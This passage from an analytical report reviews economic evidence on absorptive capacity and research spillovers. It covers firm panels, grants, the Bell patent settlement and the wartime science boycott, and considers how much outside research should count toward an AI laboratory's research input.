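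Leahy and Neary have a further complaint about γ, which is that it does not depend on how much outside research there is. A firm that can use 70 per cent of a thousand papers could also use 70 per cent of a hundred thousand. They discuss an alternative by the economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, in which

usable outside research = (1−h) M^h X^(1−h)

X is rivals' total research, and h is difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. When h is 0.5, doubling the outside research raises the usable amount by only 41 per cent unless the firm also expands. This seems closer to the position of a research team that can't read papers as fast as its field publishes them.

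### Why leaks can encourage research

Economists traditionally expected spillovers to discourage research, since a firm that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with rivals that did not. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, spillovers also encourage research, because a firm builds its ability to use outside knowledge by doing research, and it gains more from that ability when rivals leak more knowledge.

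On balance, spillovers can encourage or discourage research. They are more likely to encourage it when learning is difficult, because a firm's own research then adds more to its absorptive capacity and rivals struggle to use what it leaks. The same is true when a rival's progress does little harm to the firm's profits. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe the firms' research efforts as complements. They add that even if spillovers raise total research, firms may still do more or less than would be best for society.

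The result implies that inside and outside research effort may rise together. A promising university paper can lead a laboratory to hire people to pursue it. The laboratory's staff then grows partly because of outside research, and the effects of the two will be hard to separate statistically when estimating returns to AI research.

### The test in Cohen and Levinthal's own data

Nobody can observe γ directly, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for its effect on research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where there is more to learn, and especially where learning is hard. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) restates the test and its results. The sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms. Cohen and Levinthal measured research spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977, using data from the Federal Trade Commission,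 the American competition regulator.

They matched these units to a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of 11 scientific fields was to progress in their industry. The managers also rated the importance of outside sources such as universities and equipment suppliers, and the effectiveness of patents, secrecy and other ways of protecting inventions. Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of difficulty, so they assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because basic scientists rarely have the firm's problems in mind.

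The results mostly fit the prediction. In one specification, an extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with an increase in research spending of 0.189 per cent of sales. For an applied science, the coefficient was −0.080, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, with a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the field's rapid progress made it harder to follow, and the same would presumably be true of machine learning.

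The outside sources also ranked as expected. Knowledge from universities was associated with the most additional research, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not every step in the ranking was statistically significant. Strong protection against copying encouraged research more in industries that relied on applied science than in those relying on basic science, which is what we would expect if leaks give firms a stronger reason to learn where learning is hard. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research intensity rose with spillovers, though this result fell just short of significance under one of the estimation methods.

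This evidence is indirect. Industries close to basic science may spend more on research because they have better opportunities, regardless of how hard learning is. The results on copying are harder to explain that way, but they rest on the same rough division between basic and applied industries. And because the test measures spending, it doesn't give a value of γ that an analyst could apply to a laboratory.

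### Prior knowledge, gatekeepers and lock-out

In their 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal argue that absorptive capacity should depend on past research because people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. They cite an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm likewise finds it easier to use a discovery close to its existing work. It also benefits from some variety in its staff's knowledge, because it cannot predict where the next useful idea will come from.

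Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues. A gatekeeper's knowledge is not enough if those colleagues lack the background to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal think it is better to expose many employees to outside work when a field changes quickly and nobody can tell which team will need a new idea. A laboratory where one researcher follows outside work closely may therefore absorb less than one where most researchers read a little of it.

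Hiring is only a partial shortcut to absorptive capacity, because much of what a researcher needs to know concerns the firm's own systems, routines and problems, which new technical staff take a long time to learn. This suggests that γ should depend on a firm's accumulated research stock as well as on this year's headcount. Dreyfus assumes the opposite, that past research contributes nothing because the technology changes too fast. The truth for AI is probably somewhere in between, and in either case a laboratory that has just doubled its staff should not expect an immediate jump in absorptive capacity.

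Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme case they call lock-out. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss signs that the field has become valuable, and by the time it recognises them, catching up has become more expensive. They cite the policy writer Robert Reich, who worried that Monsanto's exit from one kind of silicon manufacturing might be permanent. In a weighted series, lock-out would mean that an entire outside field gets a weight near zero, however much good work it produced.

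Finding outside knowledge also takes effort. The 1989 model assumes that leaked knowledge reaches the firm without any search and only has to be understood. Dreyfus adds a separate cost of search, such as attending meetings, reading product literature and taking competitors' products apart. Search and the firm's own research then raise each other's value, since a firm gains little from finding ideas it cannot use.

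### Learning from the leading country

Griffith and colleagues tested the idea on productivity instead of spending. They followed manufacturing industries in 12 OECD countries and measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In each industry and year, they treated the most productive country as the technological frontier and measured how far behind it the others were. A country far behind has more to learn, so if research helps it learn, an extra unit of research should raise its productivity growth by more than it would at the frontier.

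In simplified form, the part of the equation that concerns research is

productivity growth = ρ(R/Y) + φ(R/Y) × gap + other terms

R/Y is research spending as a share of output, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the frontier's productivity divided by the country's own. The coefficient ρ (rho) measures the effect of research on innovation, and φ (phi) measures its additional effect on catching up. In the preferred estimate, based on 1,822 observations from 1974 to 1990, ρ was 0.418 (standard error 0.179) and φ was 1.022 (standard error 0.344).

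In a related estimate that also allows for education, spending one more percentage point of output on research was associated with productivity growth about 0.42 points higher each year in the United States, which was usually the leader. In Finland, where manufacturing was only a little over half as productive as the frontier, the figure was 0.95. More than half of the benefit in Finland therefore came through catching up. In the version they published in 2004, Griffith and colleagues still concluded that research matters for both innovation and catch-up.

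The interaction is consistent with absorptive capacity, but the data don't measure knowledge transfer. Research may have a high return in a lagging industry for other reasons, such as easy improvements that local engineers could find without studying the leader.

The result is also difficult to apply to AI. The equation rules out any learning by the country at the frontier, since its gap is zero, so it suits a laboratory trying to catch up with a more efficient rival better than the leading laboratory. A leader can still learn from a university group that has never trained a large model, because the group can be far behind in overall efficiency but ahead on one idea.

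### Drug companies that publish

The pharmaceutical industry offers a closer parallel to a laboratory that draws on academic science. Cockburn and Henderson (1997), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, traced the discovery and development of 21 significant drugs and interviewed senior managers and scientists. They found that knowledge often moved in both directions between companies and publicly funded researchers. To maintain these connections, companies had to do their own basic research and adopt suitable internal incentives.

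They then measured each company's connections by counting papers its scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. Better-connected companies obtained more important patents per dollar of research. The version published a year later, *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1998), describes in-house basic research and rewards for publishing as investments in absorptive capacity.

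Joint papers are a more specific measure than a research budget because each one is a record of academics and company researchers working together. The correlation still doesn't establish that these connections caused the patents, since academics may prefer to work with companies that are already good at research.

### Does research spending measure learning?

Most of this evidence uses research spending to measure absorptive capacity, but the same spending also pays for invention. A firm that is good at inventing may spend heavily on research and also benefit from its rivals' ideas, even if the spending did not improve its ability to learn. *R&D/Returns Causality* tests this explanation against Cohen and Levinthal's. It allows firms to differ in how much they gain from rivals and in how much output they get from their own research, a trait it calls organisational IQ. Firms with a higher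 organisational IQ did invest more in research. But after accounting for both differences, absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant, and research investment had no effect on a firm's ability to benefit from spillovers.

Cohen and Levinthal's test partly avoids the problem because it measures how research spending responds to the difficulty of learning. Griffith and colleagues control for constant differences in productivity growth among 113 country-industry pairs. When they also let the return to research vary freely across the pairs, the median return is 2.42 among those far from the frontier and 0.17 among those close to it. This answers part of the objection for industries, but it doesn't show whether individual firms learn more when they do more research.

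A study by the economist Katharine Wakelin, cited by Leahy and Neary, used one data set to classify exporting firms as innovators or non-innovators and another to measure spillovers. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to spillovers, but this may be because innovators are abler firms. *Learning, Internal Research, and Spillovers* comes closer to separating learning from internal projects, using data on how industrial laboratories divide their research between the two.

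The objection is serious, but it affects counting less than it may appear to. If absorptive capacity is a fixed trait, γ still differs between firms, and outside ideas still need somebody inside to use them. But γ no longer rises as a firm grows, so an analyst could give each laboratory a constant weight on outside research without adjusting it for hiring. The absence of an effect among established firms might also mean that most of them already do enough research that doing more adds little to γ. More research could still raise γ substantially at a young laboratory.

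### Three readings of absorptive capacity

Outside researchers count in the model, although people sometimes take the need for inside researchers to mean that research input is just M, the laboratory's own effort. In the example with 100 researchers and a difficulty of 80, the firm gains 814 units of knowledge. It would gain nothing without its own researchers and 100 units without the outside pool, so the losses are 814 and 714 units. They add up to more than the total gain because most of this knowledge depends on both groups, and so no calculation can divide the credit cleanly between them.

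The model supports counting outsiders only through the insiders who can use their work, so that research input is M + γ(M)S. An outsider's contribution can still be large. This reading rules out adding every machine learning author to a laboratory's headcount at full weight, or treating a constant number of outsiders as a constant contribution while the laboratory is still learning to use their work.

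The time insiders spend absorbing outside work is also research input. If 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers spend their days reading papers and reproducing results, a headcount of 100 already includes them, and subtracting them because they invented nothing would understate the laboratory's effort. But their hours cover only the work of using outside ideas. Other people did the work of producing those ideas, so counting both is not double counting.

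The amount of absorbing time can be substantial. Denrell and colleagues, in *Absorptive Capacity and Knowledge Production*, model a group of n people who each spend a fraction q of their time on individual learning and the rest learning from one another. The group's total payoff is

nwq + n(1−q)s(n−1)q

where w is the payoff to individual learning and s is the rate at which each person benefits from another's learning. (They write θ for s.) Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives a best value of

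q = 1/2 + w/(2s(n−1))

as long as this is below 1. In a large group, q approaches one half, so people should spend nearly half their time learning from others. That fraction follows from the simple form of the model, and real laboratories may be far from it. Still, it shows how a headcount could include a great deal of absorption without containing any information about the size of the outside pool. If the share of time spent absorbing stays constant, the headcount's growth rate is unaffected. If a laboratory moves people from reproducing published work to inventing its own methods, its research has changed in a way that the headcount will miss.

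The choice of reading matters for automation. If AI systems took over a laboratory's research and M grew without limit, γ would approach 1 and the laboratory would soon use nearly everything within its reach. But S would still depend on how much people elsewhere discovered and disclosed. The readings also predict different outcomes if outside science shrank while a laboratory's staff stayed the same, and natural experiments on public science can help test this.

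## What firm data and natural experiments find

The weight θ, which converts outside research into units of a laboratory's own research, has to be estimated from evidence on outcomes. Panel studies follow many firms for many years and test whether a firm does better when its external research pool grows. Natural experiments use an event, such as a war or an antitrust settlement, that changed the supply of outside research or access to it for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

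### Firms that share technology but not customers

The best-known panel estimates come from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who followed about 700 listed American firms from 1981 to 2001. The firms averaged more than 18,000 employees, and manufacturers did 81 per cent of the research. For each firm, the economists built one pool of other firms' research weighted by similarity of patents and another weighted by similarity of sales.

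They needed two pools because other firms' research can help or hurt a firm. In their model, a firm has one neighbour that uses the same technology but sells to different customers, and another that sells to the same customers but uses different technology. When the technological neighbour does more research, the firm learns from it, so its patents, productivity and market value should rise. More research by the competitor should lower the firm's market value but leave its patents and productivity unchanged, because the firm still knows as much as before. In both cases, the firm's own research spending could rise or fall.

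The test works only if the two pools move differently, and they did, with a correlation of 0.32 between their changes. The regressions also compare each firm with its own past record and remove changes common to all firms in a given year. In the 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues report that without the comparison to a firm's own record, the market-value results were reversed, with competitors' research appearing to raise a firm's value and technological neighbours' research appearing to lower it.

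Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015 (2006 for patents). The table gives the elasticities from both samples. An elasticity of 0.19 means that a one per cent larger pool was associated with a 0.19 per cent higher outcome.

| Outcome | Technology pool, original sample | Technology pool, longer sample | Technology pool, longer sample, tax instruments | Competitors' pool, longer sample |
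|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to capital | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Productivity | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Own research relative to sales | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Most of these results fit the model. Competitors' research lowers a firm's market value and has no detectable effect on its productivity. The exception is the negative effect on patents. Lucking and colleagues suggest that competition makes patenting less worthwhile. If so, patents are an imperfect measure of what a firm knows.

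Both studies converted the elasticities into rates of return. The private return counts what a firm gains from its own research, including sales it takes from competitors. The social return counts the extra output of all firms, so it includes gains from borrowed ideas but not sales that move from one firm to another. Bloom and colleagues estimated a social return of 55 per cent and a private return of 21 per cent. Lucking and colleagues estimated 58 and 14 per cent. In the study by Bloom and colleagues, small firms generated lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches, where few others could use their results.

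Lucking and colleagues found no lasting decline in spillovers. The elasticity of productivity with respect to spillovers was 0.206 in the late 1980s and 0.196 after 2010. The elasticity of market value was 48 per cent higher during the decade around the dot-com boom and then fell back, but the productivity elasticity barely changed in those years. Some of the boom in measured spillovers may have come from share prices rather than learning, which is a reason to be wary of using company valuations to study AI spillovers today.

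### From elasticities to a weight on outsiders

Calculating θ requires the ratio of μ (the elasticity for the pool) to γ (the elasticity for own research), and the regressions provide estimates of both. In the original sample, the productivity elasticities were 0.191 for the pool and 0.043 for the firm's own research stock, a ratio of 4.4. The patent elasticities were 0.417 and 0.104, a ratio of 4.0. On either measure, a 1% increase in the whole pool was associated with about four times as large a gain for a typical firm as a 1% increase in its own research.

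In the longer sample, the ratio is 1.7 for patents but 15.7 for productivity, mainly because the own-research elasticity in the productivity regression drops to 0.015. That elasticity is probably too low. Firms' employment and capital include their researchers and laboratories, so some of the effect of research shows up as an effect of ordinary labour and capital. Comparing each firm only with itself also removes the large, lasting differences between firms and leaves small yearly changes, in which measurement error matters more.

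A large pool of outside research can be valuable in total even if each dollar of it is worth little to the firm. In the original sample, the average pool was about 42 times the average firm's own stock ($25.3 billion against $0.6 billion). Dividing the ratios of 4.4 and 4.0 by 42 gives a θ of about 0.1, so a dollar of research in the pool was worth about as much to the firm as 10 cents of its own research. The longer sample gives estimates from 2 to 17 cents.

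It is unclear whether an analyst studying AI should use the ratio of 4 or the θ of 0.1. For the invented laboratory with a stock of 1,000 and a pool of 3,900, outside research makes up 80 per cent of the total with a ratio of 4 but only 28 per cent with a θ of 0.1. The two agree only for an organisation whose pool is about 40 times its own stock. Frontier laboratories probably do a much larger share of the research in their field than a typical listed firm did, so the firm data allow a wide range of estimates for the share that comes from outside research.

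### When neighbours share opportunities

These estimates could reflect shared opportunities instead of firms learning from each other. If a discovery in chemistry made better batteries possible, every battery firm might do more research and improve its products without learning anything from the others. Bloom and colleagues credit this worry to Griliches and treat it as a case of what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem.

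Bloom and colleagues used only the part of the changes in the pool of neighbours' research that taxes could predict. A firm's neighbours may do more research because their taxes fell, and this has no obvious connection to new opportunities in their field. American states introduced research tax credits at different times and rates, so the cost of research depended on where a firm's inventors worked. The federal credit also varied between firms, because it rewarded research above a base that depended on each firm's history. From 1981 to 1989 the base was the firm's average over the previous three years, and from 1990 it was the average for 1984 to 1988.

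In the longer sample, this hardly changes the patent estimate and slightly raises the productivity estimate, but it cuts the market-value estimate by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues suggest that good news about a technology raises share prices and research spending together. Shared opportunities thus seem to distort the market-value estimate much more than the productivity estimate. However, firms in the same field often cluster in the same states, which makes the effect of a neighbour's tax cut harder to separate from that of a firm's own.

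The evidence from taxes does not show that the weights are right. The economist Wolfgang Keller devised a test for that, using work on spillovers between countries. *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1995) studied 22 countries and weighted each trading partner's research by its share of a country's imports. *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (Keller, 1998) replaced the real import shares with random ones and reran the regressions. On average, the random shares produced spillovers at least as large and explained productivity at least as well.

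Coe and Hoffmaister (1999) replied in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?* that Keller's random shares were nearly equal, so each country's pool was close to a plain average of foreign research. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a country has 21 partners, and each partner's weight is a random number between 0 and 1, rescaled so the weights sum to one. The weighted average will typically differ from the plain average by only about an eighth of the standard deviation among the partners. When Coe and Hoffmaister used random weights that varied more, they no longer found spillovers.

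The reply defends the claim that foreign research matters, but much of Keller's criticism still holds. If nearly equal weights do as well as import shares, the regressions cannot show that ideas arrive with imports. Productivity and a plain average of foreign research both rise steadily in most countries, so almost any pool of foreign research will appear to explain productivity.

Firm panels have less of this problem because they cover hundreds of firms and remove the changes common to all firms in each year. The size of the estimate still depends on the weights. When Lucking and colleagues replaced Jaffe's cosine with the Mahalanobis measure, which counts links between fields, the market-value elasticity rose by about 60 per cent and the productivity elasticity by 14 per cent.

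The problem is worse for AI than it was for countries because there are few frontier laboratories, their records are short, and research effort has grown at nearly all of them. Before preferring one set of weights because it fits the record of progress, an analyst should shuffle the weights at random and check that the fit gets worse.

### Grants, licences and a boycott

In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Some states topped up the federal grants that their firms won, without making them compete again, so similar projects received different amounts of money depending on where and when the firm applied. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to measure how much the extra money increased patenting, both by the recipients and by everyone else working on related technologies. Because they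 did not rely on citations, they could also detect borrowing that citations did not record.

For every patent that grant recipients produced, others produced three more. About 60 per cent of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted. Similarly, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found that an extra $10 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, led to 2.3 more private patents (summarised in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023). More than half of the patents resulting from such grants concerned diseases other than those the grants targeted. Spillover weights that drop to zero outside an organisation's own field would leave out these benefits.

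While the grants changed how much research outsiders did, a 1956 antitrust settlement changed what firms could do with existing research. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. These were about 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later citations to these patents with citations to similar patents owned by other companies.

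Other companies built more on the Bell patents in the first five years after the settlement, with citations rising by about 17 per cent. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, where Bell still controlled the equipment market, free licences had no measurable effect. Anybody could already read the patents, so the settlement made existing ideas cheaper and safer to use rather than revealing new ones. How open a source is therefore depends on legal rights and market power as well as publication.

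The First World War split scientists into Allied and Central camps and cut them off from research they had been using. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their counterparts in the defeated countries for several years. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign research with those whose fields had relied on the best domestic research.

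After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

This is close to the case in which outside science shrinks while inside staff stay the same. Research output fell, as we would expect if research input includes the outside knowledge that insiders can use, but not if it counts only insiders. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but most of them should have affected both groups of scientists within a country. The difference between the top 1 and top 3 per cent also suggests that an average paper deserves far less weight than an outstanding one, so the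 number of papers could grow quickly without adding much that a laboratory can use.

### Three products of university science

Universities publish papers, train researchers and patent inventions, and studies of public science often measure these together. Arora and colleagues measured them separately, using a sample of 3,372 listed American firms between 1986 and 2015. For each firm and year, they measured how much work of each kind relevant to the firm universities and other public institutions had produced. They then looked at the firm's own patents, publications and research spending, and counted the eminent scientists it employed using the directory *American Men & Women of Science*.

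They measured relevance in three ways. For papers, they divided science into 25 broad fields and weighted each field by its share of the firm's recent publications. For university patents, they used the firm's mix of patent classes. For people, they used a language model to compare the abstracts of doctoral dissertations with those of the firm's patents. In December 2000, for example, Arifur Rahman completed a doctorate at MIT on the wiring inside computer chips. The comparison placed his dissertation close to 15 patents of the chip maker Lattice, which hired him in 2001.

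Universities and companies often respond to the same opportunities, so Arora and colleagues needed a source of change in public science that was unrelated to technology. They used the membership of the congressional subcommittees that decide federal agencies' budgets. Research budgets tended to be larger when more Democrats sat on the relevant subcommittee and smaller when the majority party had a wider margin. Arora and colleagues used these patterns to predict each agency's budget, then traced the predicted money to the fields, doctoral supervisors and patent classes that the agency supported, and from there to the firms working on similar things.

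In simple regressions, all three kinds of university science were associated with more corporate patents. Using predicted budgets changed the elasticity for university patents from 0.02 to −0.14. The next table gives the elasticities with all three kinds in the same regression.

| Firm's outcome | Public-sector papers | New PhDs | University patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.021 | 0.338 | −0.256 |
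| Publications | −0.008 | 0.139 | −0.162 |
| Eminent scientists employed | 0.015 | 0.047 | −0.033 |
| Research spending | 0.014 | 0.225 | −0.203 |

Arora and colleagues find that when universities trained 10 per cent more relevant PhDs, firms produced about 3 per cent more patents. They also report that an increase of one standard deviation in PhDs raises corporate patents by 53 per cent. This overstates the effect because they extrapolated in a straight line to a change about one and a half times the average supply of PhDs. Applying their elasticity to a change of that size gives about 38 per cent. For university patents, the same correction reduces the estimated fall from 51 per cent to about 25 per cent.

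Papers had almost no effect once the regression accounted for people and inventions. The only statistically significant estimate in that column is the small one for eminent scientists. The estimate for patents is also fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly zero to 0.045. Even at the top of that range, 10 per cent more papers would be associated with less than half a per cent more patents.

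Sorting papers into 25 fields is a crude way to find the work that matters to a firm, but crude matching does not by itself make an effect vanish. Arora and colleagues matched dissertations to firms using the same 25 fields and found an elasticity of patents to PhDs of 0.43. A better objection is that ideas may reach a firm through several people. Rahman went to work for Lattice, but he also published his dissertation as an article that other companies evidently found useful. More than a hundred later patents cited it, including patents belonging to IBM and Texas Instruments.

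University patents reduced corporate research, perhaps because companies bought university inventions instead of making their own, or because start-ups used the inventions to compete with them. Buying inventions would have left the companies better off, but university patents lowered their market value, so Arora and colleagues think competition was the stronger effect. They estimate that the growth of university patents and PhDs together reduced the average firm's patents by 1.5 per cent a year between 1986 and 2015.

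None of these outcomes measures productivity. A company that adopts a university's method and stops developing its own may patent less and still have better technology. Dyevre (2023) found that public research raised productivity, particularly at smaller firms. In Dyevre's model, the decline in public research accounts for about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between 1950 and 2017. Public science may therefore do more for the economy than the patents of large firms suggest.

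The results also differ between firms on the technological frontier and other firms. Arora and colleagues counted a firm as on the frontier in any year when it ranked in the top tenth for patents that combined technologies in new ways. For these firms, the elasticity of patents with respect to PhDs was about 0.39, against 0.26 for the rest, and the harm from university patents disappeared. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the definition of a frontier firm uses patents from the same year as the outcome. In computing and software, the effects of PhDs and university patents were not clearly different from those in other industries.

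The version accepted by *Management Science*, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports that papers matter more to frontier firms, which the 2023 version did not test, and that the same is true in the life sciences. It also describes the average effect of papers more cautiously, as "little direct contemporaneous response", which does not rule out slower or less direct effects.

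### Counting papers or counting PhDs

Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), a blog post on the findings, mentions a famous chef who published his restaurant's recipes and stayed in business. The written instructions were not enough for others to cook as he did. If AI research is similar, an analyst should care more about who joins a laboratory than about how many papers its staff could have read.

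PhDs who join a laboratory become insiders, and an ordinary headcount already includes them, so adding a separate series for PhDs hired would count them twice. The headcount leaves out the knowledge they bring. A recruit who spent five years at a university working on efficient training methods counts as one researcher, the same as a recruit with no such background. If new staff bring the same amount of knowledge per head every year, the headcount still grows at the same rate as the laboratory's research input, and the estimate of r, the returns to research, is unaffected. If a laboratory gradually replaces generalists with specialists, its headcount grows more slowly than its research input, and the estimate of r is too high.

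Papers and people also add up differently across laboratories, because many laboratories can use the same paper but a researcher has only one employer. If most outside knowledge arrives with new staff, one laboratory's gain is partly another's loss. Hiring from a rival then adds to the industry's total research input only to the extent that the researcher's old colleagues keep what they learned.

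The choice of measure can also change the growth rate. Arora and colleagues report that between 1981 and 2016, the number of American university papers in science and engineering grew by about 75 per cent, the number of science PhDs roughly doubled, and university patents increased 25-fold. These increases equal about 0.016, 0.020 and 0.092 log points a year. For science as a whole, counting papers or PhDs would give similar growth rates, but counting patents would make the input appear to grow about five times as fast.

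The elasticity of 0.34 for PhDs should not be used as μ, the elasticity for outside research. Arora and colleagues measured the supply of relevant PhDs, whether or not the firm hired any of them. In their model, a larger supply helps a firm by making researchers cheaper to employ, not by giving it free ideas. Outside research can still be valuable despite the tiny elasticity for papers. Doctoral students learn by doing the research that goes into papers, so a country that stopped producing papers would soon stop producing PhDs.

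If AI systems did a laboratory's research, the difference between learning from papers and learning from people could shrink, because a system that could read and test every new paper might get more from the literature than human staff do. It would still miss what researchers know but have not written down.

### What could apply to AI laboratories

The finding that organisations benefit from other people's research probably holds for AI. The evidence comes from firm panels covering three decades, from energy and medical grants, and from scientists who lost access to foreign work. These studies differ in their methods and weaknesses, so shared opportunities are unlikely to explain all of their results. Setting θ to zero, which means counting only a laboratory's own staff, is hard to defend.

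The size of the effect transfers to AI much less well. The panels contain only listed companies, so they would have included few young AI laboratories. Lucking and colleagues also dropped firms with less than four years of data and firms whose sales or employment jumped sharply from one year to the next. The estimates therefore describe established companies in fairly settled fields. The research stocks used in the estimates lose 15 per cent a year, and Arora and colleagues grouped dissertations into five-year periods, during which AI methods can change completely.

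The results on university patents depend heavily on the patent system. A university patent gives a start-up the right to exclude an established company, which is probably one reason such patents hurt large firms. A training method that a university publishes without a patent gives nobody that right, so there is less reason to expect it to reduce an AI laboratory's own research. The Bell settlement is also an uncertain guide, because it freed inventions that the patents had already described publicly, while a method that an AI laboratory keeps secret has no public description for others to use.

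Scientists' work suffered badly when they lost access to the best foreign research, yet the average listed firm barely responded to new publications. Absorptive capacity could explain both results, because the scientists were already doing research at the frontier of their fields and most firms were not. The stronger response to papers among frontier firms fits this explanation. Frontier AI laboratories are more like the scientists, since they employ many people who could have written the papers they read. If the explanation is right, AI papers, or at least the few very good ones, deserve more weight than the average in Arora and colleagues' data implies.

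All of this assumes that outsiders keep publishing. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 papers by company scientists and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals used it. So if competition leads laboratories to publish less, a weight estimated from the years when they published freely will overstate what each can still learn from the others.

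## What publications, citations and job moves show about AI laboratories

Outside knowledge reaches a frontier laboratory through the papers and code its staff read and through the people it hires. Knowledge leaves by the same two routes. An external research pool should include only the inward flow, but much of the available data covers the outward flow, such as what companies publish and how often others cite it.

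### Who writes the papers and who cites them

Universities write most AI papers, but companies build nearly all the notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Among the 2024 papers with an identifiable employer, universities produced 68.1 per cent and companies 11.5 per cent. Of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies made 87 and universities one.

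Neither figure measures the share of useful ideas that come from outside. A company can build a model largely from university methods, and most university papers contribute to no model. Counting only the most-cited papers removes some of the irrelevant ones. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of the top 100 for 2024. The count of six misses some company research because it excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers.

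Reference lists are better evidence of what company researchers read. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) sorted papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 into university, company and joint work. In all three groups, more than half of the references were to university papers. But in company papers that share has fallen since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

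The weights in an external pool depend on how often company researchers cite the average paper from each source. Universities write most of the papers available to cite, so company researchers may well cite the average university paper less often than the average company paper, even though just over half of their citations go to universities.

The weight on universities is probably lower still for research that needs a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues identified 642 papers that mention hardware such as graphics processors. These papers cited university work less than other papers, even when matched by year, authors, institutions and number of references. Mentioning a processor is a weak sign of large-scale work, and 512 of the 642 papers came from universities. Still, frontier models need far more computation than almost anything else in the field, so an average for all language research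 is likely to overstate how much developers of these models cite universities.

### Has company research become more insular?

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 by source of funding. Company-funded papers rose from 4 per cent of the total in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell slightly to 9 per cent in 2022.

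The study's result is modest, although its full title refers to "greater insularity". In company-funded papers, the share of references to other company-funded papers was about 2 percentage points above the average for all groups. Papers with public or charitable funding, and papers with no declared funding, favoured their own groups more strongly.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with company papers favouring other company papers more than university papers favoured other university papers. The two studies define company research differently. Gnewuch and Ruas count a university paper with a company grant as company-funded, but a paper by a company's own employees may list no funder and be counted as unfunded. Employment is the better definition for a laboratory's external pool. By that definition, company researchers turned somewhat towards each other's work up to 2022. Neither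 study separates frontier laboratories from other companies or covers the years after 2022.

Gnewuch and Ruas also measured how often others cited each group's papers, which is evidence of outward flow. The median company-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. They also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Those percentages are each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this measure favours the smallest group, and the medians are a safer comparison.

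Their data also give a rough lag for published research. The papers most often cited work that was two years old, and the average age of cited work was 4.8 years in company-funded papers and 5.0 in unfunded ones. A lag of about two years would therefore be a reasonable starting point for an external pool, although it includes the time authors spent writing and waiting for publication after they began using an idea.

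### What laboratories no longer publish

When OpenAI began in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI later released its GPT-2 model in stages, and that from GPT-3 onwards it and much of the industry kept secret their training procedures and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

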